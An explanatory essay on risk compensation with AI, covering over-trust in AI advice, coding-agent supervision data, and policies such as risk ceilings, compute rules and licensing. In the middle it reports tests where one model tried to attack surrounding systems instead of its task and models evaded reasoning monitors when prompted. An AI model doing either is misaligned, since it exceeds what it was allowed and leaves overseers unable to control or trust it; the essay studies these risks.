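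Some owners trust the systems far beyond what they can do. Neither General Motors' Super Cruise nor Tesla's Autopilot made a car self-driving, but in a 2022 survey by the institute, 53 percent of Super Cruise users and 42 percent of Autopilot users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving.

In 2024 the institute and a sister organisation reported little evidence that such partial automation prevented crashes, whereas automatic emergency braking had roughly halved the number of cars running into the one ahead. Emergency braking acts only in the last moments before a crash, so drivers notice little difference on an ordinary trip. Lane centring takes over a task for the whole journey, which gives drivers time to look at their phones. Inattention may therefore have cancelled its benefit, or it may never have made driving much safer. Crash records are not enough to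 tell which explanation is right.

### When people stop checking advice

Experiments can separate the effect of better AI advice from differences in who chooses to use it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua asked 181 professional recruiters to judge job applications and randomly gave them AI help of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse AI. A real improvement in the AI therefore backfired, at least for accuracy in one task.

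People can also trust advice that is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 percent. The experiment did not vary how reliable the AI seemed, so it shows how strongly people rely on advice but not how that reliance changes as AI becomes safer.

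The wording of an AI system's answers can change how much people trust them, even if the system itself stays the same. Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people medical questions and showed them answers from an AI search tool. When the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with the AI less often and answered more questions correctly. Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. A developer could therefore make users less careful just by changing a model's style.

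Checking less can be reasonable. Suppose checking an AI's work takes one minute and catches 90 percent of errors, and each error that gets through wastes 100 minutes. Before an improvement, the AI makes an error in 5 percent of tasks.

| True error rate | Does the user check? | Errors that get through per 1,000 tasks | Average time lost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Yes | 5 | 1.5 minutes |
| 0.5% | Yes | 0.5 | 1.05 minutes |
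| 0.5% | No | 5 | 0.5 minutes |
| 2% | Yes | 2 | 1.2 minutes |
| 2% | No | 20 | 2 minutes |

When the error rate falls to 0.5 percent, the user does best to stop checking. As many errors get through as before, so the offset is 100 percent, but her trust is justified because she loses much less time. If the errors hurt other people, her choice may still be wrong for everyone taken together.

In the last two rows, the error rate has fallen only to 2 percent, but the user believes it is 0.5 percent. Because of this excess trust, she stops checking, loses more time than she would by continuing to check, and lets through four times as many errors as before the improvement. A researcher who measured only how often she checked would see the same change in both cases.

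### Supervising coding agents

Programmers who use coding agents can approve each action before the agent takes it, or let the agent proceed and step in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent act without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

The same experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work an agent does between messages from the user), compared with 5 percent for new users. Counting approvals alone would therefore exaggerate how careless these users had become. But an interruption can come too late if the agent has already deleted something, and people who disliked the tool probably stopped using it long before their 750th session.

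The danger of dropping approvals also depends on how many dangerous commands users caught when approving them. If ordinary users caught only 13.6 percent, as Anthropic's paid testers did, raising the share of sessions without approvals from 20 to 40 percent would let through only about 3 percent more dangerous commands. The increase would be far larger for programmers who read every command carefully.

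Another measure of trust is how long agents work without stopping. Anthropic found that the longest turns, the top 0.1 percent, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was fairly smooth, without sharp jumps when new models came out. This suggests that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent or giving it more ambitious work. The added trust may have been justified. Judging that would require comparing the growth in autonomy with how often unattended work caused harm, which the study did not do.

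### Why safety and capability are hard to separate

Capability and safety usually improve in the same release. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent on one set of simulated computer tasks and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took about 75 minutes. People would give Astra more work for those gains alone. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also promises better results with fewer output tokens, the pieces of text a model produces, so that customers can do more within their usage limits. Any extra use that this ordinary efficiency gain brings is rebound in the original sense.

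Computing shortages and government requests also affect exposure. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September 2026 because Astra was using so much computing power. A safety gain that month could have done little to increase the number of Pro users. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration had asked OpenAI in June to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and to approve access customer by customer. A researcher who looked only at dates and usage might mistake either limit for the company's own caution.

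Greater danger can also lead to stronger safeguards. Companies add their strongest safeguards to their most dangerous models, so safeguards and danger will rise together even if neither developers nor users respond to safeguards by taking more risks. Cohen and Einav faced the same problem in studying seat belts, because people wear them more where driving is dangerous.

It can even be unclear whether safety improved. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task, Sol tried to attack 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. However, zero failures in 100 tests, for example, would still be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. OpenAI also found that models of Astra's class could evade monitoring of their reasoning when testers told them to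 try. If Astra behaves better in tests but is harder to monitor in use, the hazard per use could have risen or fallen.

### A study that could isolate the effect

Researchers could separate a safeguard's direct effect from users' responses to it by randomly assigning both the safeguard and what users are told about it. They would give programmers the same coding agent for several weeks, in a closed environment where its mistakes could do no real damage. Half the programmers would have a new safeguard. Researchers would tell half of those with the safeguard, and half of those without it, that they had it. The results might look like this.

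| Harmful incidents per 1,000 hours (invented figures) | Users hear nothing | Users hear they are protected |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20 | 26 |
| Safeguard | 10 | 13 |

In the left column, where behaviour is nearly fixed, the safeguard reduces incidents from 20 to 10. Users who know about the safeguard have 13 incidents, so their response offsets 30 percent of the gain. The top right figure shows the effect of false security, and the researchers would have to tell those users the truth afterwards. Capability is the same in all four groups, so it cannot explain the differences.

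The study would have to record how many tasks users delegated, changes in the kind of work they delegated, and harm to other people. It would also have to last long enough for habits to change, since the drivers in the insurance institute's study grew less attentive over a month. A bigger difficulty is that failures are rare. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent higher incident rate (13 incidents for every 10), researchers would need about 200 incidents in one group and 260 in the other. If one task in 10,000 went wrong, that would take about two million tasks per group. Researchers would probably have to plant failures, as Anthropic did with its dangerous command.

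Nobody can run such an experiment on developers, who are few and release only a handful of major models a year. But before testing a safeguard, a company could record which models it would release, and when, if the safeguard passed and if it failed. An outside auditor could then compare the two plans with what the company did. The gap between the two planned release dates would show how much the safeguard had sped up the release, even if the model's capability and price had improved in the meantime. Staff might write plans that made them look cautious, so the auditor would also need the company's internal records of how it decided.

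## Rules that stop extra use from cancelling safety gains

A fuel-efficiency standard limits how much fuel a car may burn per kilometre, but not how far people drive. A fuel tax can stop people from driving more by keeping the cost per kilometre from falling as cars become more efficient. A cap limits the total fuel that drivers can burn, because the government issues permits for only a certain amount.

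Suppose a country's drivers use 100 units of fuel a year, and a new standard cuts the fuel needed per kilometre by 20 percent. If nobody drove further, fuel use would fall to 80 units. The table shows total fuel use if drivers respond weakly to cheaper driving, if they respond strongly, and if they respond weakly but rising incomes also make them want to drive 20 percent more at any given cost.

| Policy | Elasticity −0.5 | Elasticity −1.5 | Elasticity −0.5 and 20% more demand |
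|---|---|---|---|
| Standard alone | 89 | 112 | 107 |
| Standard and a 25% fuel tax | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Standard and a cap of 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |

With the standard alone, extra driving offsets about half of the fuel saving in the first column and more than all of it in the second. The tax cancels the improvement in running costs (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), so driving a mile costs the same as before, but it can't stop growth in driving that comes from higher incomes. Under the cap, permit prices rise until people give up the extra trips. In the last column, fuel ends up costing 80 percent more than at the start.

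While the cap binds, meaning that people would burn more fuel without it, a rebound therefore cannot raise emissions from these cars. But a further efficiency gain can't lower them either. If cars needed another 10 percent less fuel per kilometre, drivers would still burn 80 units but travel 11 percent further. The government would have to lower the cap to turn that gain into lower emissions.

A limit on emissions per unit of output is much weaker than a cap. Suppose a power company makes 100 units of electricity and emits 100 tons of carbon dioxide, and a new rule limits its average to 0.8 tons per unit. The company could close some of its dirty plants, or it could keep them all running and add 33 units from cleaner plants that emit 0.2 tons per unit. Its average would then fall to 0.8, but its total emissions would rise to 107 tons. Every clean unit lowers the average and so allows more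 dirty ones, which means the rule partly works as a subsidy for producing more. Emissions might not rise in practice, because the company would need buyers for a third more electricity. Gan's paper on risk ceilings for AI cites a 2009 study by Holland and colleagues for the finding that such standards can expand output.

### Rules on each model

An AI rule that limited average failures per request would have the same loophole. Suppose a developer's agents carry out 1,000 risky tasks and cause 10 harmful incidents, and the limit is 5 incidents per 1,000 requests. The developer could comply by answering another 1,000 harmless questions. A limit on each model's risk closes that loophole but doesn't limit the number of models, as with the company that releases two models instead of one.

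The US government's main rules for frontier AI apply to individual models. Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* describes an order that asks developers to submit certain advanced models to federal agencies 30 days before release. The agencies are supposed to use that time to find and fix security weaknesses that the models could exploit. This could reduce the harm each model does, but a participating developer can still release as many models as it likes.

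The White House Accord on Super Intelligence also leaves speed and scale to the companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president. It is one page long, and Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Each company agrees to set up controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, and an internal team to check that the controls work. An outside auditor then assesses the controls, and a committee of the company's board reviews the results.

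The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it leaves open the possibility of making these steps law later. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

Better audits could still make each model safer and correct a developer's false confidence. However, even a strict law requiring all four layers would let a company use the safety gain to move faster. In Gan's model of three competing labs, making every lab spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety leaves a 54 percent chance of catastrophe. If the labs also had to follow the common speed that was jointly best for them, the chance would be 4 percent. The Accord does nothing to close this gap,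 though the gap's size is uncertain because both figures come from one pessimistic scenario.

### Slowing the pace

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the Accord but called it only "a start". Earlier that month, he had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up.

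According to Gan's summary of the argument, slower progress could give safety research and testing an extra year or two. In November 2026 Amodei proposed waiting before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

A delay slows AI development more if it comes before a lab can use a model internally than if it comes before public release. Suppose a lab builds a much stronger model every six months and uses each one to do much of the work on the next. If every model waits 30 days before public release, customers get it a month later, but the lab can already use it and still builds six models in three years. If each model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, the cycle could lengthen to nine months, and the lab would build four models in that time. The real slowdown would be smaller, because the lab would keep working with its older model during the wait.

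If a law fixed the wait, a lab that made its models safer could not use that gain to shorten it. The lab could still compensate in other ways, such as by making each new model a bigger step or by giving the current one to more customers.

Other pacing proposals leave similar gaps. One option Gan describes, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would reserve at least 70 percent of a lab's computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research that the lab publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, a tenth of the share Gan assumes at full speed. In Gan's model, progress would then run at about a third of full speed for the same total computing power.

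However, customers would get 70 percent of the computing power instead of 45. They would get all of it under another of the group's options, a temporary pause on improving models. Either rule slows the arrival of more dangerous models but could greatly increase the use of existing ones. Gan's model would not capture this effect, because it assumes that the danger of an AI model in use depends on its capability and how long it stays in use, not on how many tasks people give it. The extra use could matter a lot for ordinary accidents, which rise with the number of tasks.

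### A ceiling on monthly risk

The AI Futures Project also proposes limiting the risk itself. Outside assessors would estimate how much existential risk each leading company creates, and no company could exceed a set level, for example 1 percent a month.

This is a limit on the rate of risk, so a company gets a new allowance every month. One company that stayed at the ceiling would create an 11 percent risk over a year and a 30 percent risk over three years. Three such companies would together create a 30 percent risk in a single year. A total limit would work more like the fuel cap. A company with a total allowance of 10 percent would use it up in under eleven months at 1 percent a month, and would then have to stop, however safe its next model was.

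A regulator might also want to promise that development will not take too long. The AI Futures Project thinks the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore asks when a regulator can guarantee both a ceiling of about 1 percent a month and a deadline, meaning that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months late.

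Whether a lab can meet the danger ceiling in time depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger. In Gan's scenario, the most capable model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows if nobody did safety research. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a lab used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take about 2.9 months, so it would need a little over 17 months. Development takes 18 months at full speed and may take 12 more, which gives the lab 30 months.

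The lab therefore seems able to keep both promises, but only if safety research is at least 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At half the assumed productivity, the research alone would take more than 34 months, and the lab could not keep both promises under any rule. Even 57 percent may not be enough, because the lab also needs computing power to build the models.

Gan's solution to that problem is to "learn, then replay". The lab puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows the development path it would otherwise have taken at full speed. The replay takes a smaller share of its computing power because the total keeps growing. If the total quadruples in a year, a lab that starts a year late can do the same capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use the rest for safety or customers. Under this plan, the lab keeps both promises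 if safety research is about 70 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

At that minimum, the version that uses all the spare computing power for safety leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. In Gan's model of three labs, a common rule that delays development by the same 12 months leaves a 47 percent chance, with the labs keeping only 5 percent of their computing power on safety. The comparison suggests that a delay reduces the risk much more if the labs spend it on safety research.

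Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a regulator would have to decide in advance whether to accept more delay or more risk if the research goes badly. A ceiling on risk would allow longer delays, while a rule on how labs divide their computing power would keep the dates fixed and let risk rise. If safety research went unexpectedly well, labs under the ceiling would speed up, while labs under the computing rule would keep their pace and become safer. Someone mainly worried about risk compensation should therefore prefer the computing rule, or a ceiling that the regulator lowers as methods improve.

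### Licensing releases

Guest and colleagues propose licences for the dangerous valley, where a release benefits the developer but not society. A regulator could block a release that carries more risk than society is willing to accept. In the earlier example, a licence that required a chance of catastrophe below 1 percent would prevent the harmful releases between 1 and 10 percent. Safety work that cut a system's risk from 15 percent to 5 percent would then no longer lead to its release.

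The regulator would also have to consider the systems it had already licensed. If ten systems each carried an independent 1 percent risk, their combined risk would be nearly 10 percent. Licensing each system controls total risk only if the regulator makes the test stricter as more systems come into use, or limits their number.

Guest and colleagues also want fewer people to be able to release dangerous systems on their own. They say developers should protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that a reckless group can't steal a system and release it without a licence.

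The United States has already blocked access to some models without a licensing law. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the Trump administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, which forced their removal from public access. In early August the administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier developers but did not publish it, so the public can't check its terms.

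### Choosing safety work that is hard to offset

Researchers and their funders can reduce compensation even if governments do nothing. Trammell suggests favouring safety work that developers will take a long time to offset. Suppose a safeguard cuts harmful incidents from 2 a month to 1, and the developer eventually offsets the whole gain by expanding use until there are 2 again. If that takes three months, the safeguard prevents 3 incidents. If it takes two years, it prevents 24. When the risk is a catastrophe, the delay is also valuable if people use it to find lasting protection.

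Trammell also recommends doing more to protect systems that developers already plan to release than stronger systems that they are holding back out of caution. For example, a monitor that works only on current agents makes them safer without making the next generation acceptable to release. He notes that this is only one consideration. The strongest systems may need the most protection, and companies may already be working hard to protect the systems they are about to sell, in which case outside work might just replace theirs.

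People should also compensate less for safety work whose benefits they underestimate. In the extreme case, researchers would make systems safer in secret, but Trammell points out that a developer normally has to know about a technique to use it. Users don't, so a developer could add a safeguard without advertising it, which would give users no more reason to be careless than hidden beams in car doors give drivers. When a safeguard does become public, saying plainly how little it covers would also reduce compensation.

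Finally, he advises researchers to look beyond making systems safer. They can push for rules that combine better safeguards with a limit on capability, or test models for dangerous abilities and tell developers what they find. If a developer underestimates the danger, accurate information makes it more careful. The same tests could show that a model is safer than its developer feared, and so speed up its release. That would raise total risk a little, but a developer that bore most of the harm itself would be making a better decision than before.

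### Objections to limits

Limits on AI also deprive people of the benefits of the use they prevent. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, writes that his own father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. Extra AI use, like extra driving, is worth preventing only where it harms other people more than it helps the users. In Gan's scenario, if safety research is only just productive enough for the lab to keep both promises, keeping them means that customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including all of the value in the first two years. If the regulator could rely on the productivity that Gan assumes, the lab could start with only seven and a half months of safety research, and customers would lose about 4 percent over five years. Better evidence about safety research would therefore reduce how much customers lose through caution.

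A tax on expected harm would preserve more of the valuable uses than a cap would, because people could still pay for uses worth more to them than the tax. But a company that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay for the damage afterwards, so the government would have to charge for the risk in advance, which requires estimating it.

That estimate is the weakest part of any limit on total risk. A regulator can measure fuel use in litres, but has to rely on judgement to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. If assessors put a company's risk at 1 percent a month and it is really 3 percent, a year under the ceiling carries a 31 percent risk instead of 11 percent. Companies would also have a strong reason to argue for low estimates. Under a ceiling, an illusory safety gain lets a company speed up as much as a real one does, so false security could do more damage than it would under a fixed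 limit on speed.

Computing power is easier to observe than risk, but it is an imperfect substitute. If researchers halved the computing power needed for an advance, a fixed limit would allow twice as many such advances. A rule that reserves computing power for safety has another problem, because someone has to decide which work counts as safety research. Guest and colleagues note that alignment techniques often make a system both safer and more useful, so a lab could label much of its ordinary product work as safety research.

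A limit on some developers can also shift activity to others. If half of a safe model's users moved to a rival that was twice as dangerous and the rest stopped using AI, total harm would stay the same. In Gan's model, when one of three labs slows to the speed that is best for all three together, risk falls by only 27 percent as much as it would under a rule that covered them all. The other two labs also slow down somewhat. But when the commercial prize is small compared with what the labs keep anyway, a slight slowdown by one lab can lead the others to speed up.

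A rule for every lab in one country avoids this problem at home but not abroad. If the companies agreed on the rule among themselves, it could also raise antitrust questions. The Accord's signatories plan to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan suggests that competition authorities should distinguish agreements on safety or the pace of research from agreements on prices or output.

Holding back most safety work until such rules exist would be a mistake, even though changes in behaviour might offset its benefits. Suppose a technique would prevent 100 incidents if nobody changed their behaviour, but there is a 90 percent chance of a 30 percent offset and a 10 percent chance of a 200 percent offset. The technique would prevent 70 incidents in the first case and add 100 in the second, so on average it would prevent 53. Withholding it would be better only if the chance of the larger offset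 exceeded about 41 percent. The calculation changes if the bad outcome is a catastrophe, or if the technique's main effect would be to lead a developer to release a system it would otherwise withhold.

Guest and colleagues also want alignment work to continue, and they advise governments and charities to favour projects that reduce large risks the most relative to how much they increase usefulness. Companies already have good commercial reasons to make their systems more useful, so public money spent on this may only replace what they would have spent themselves.
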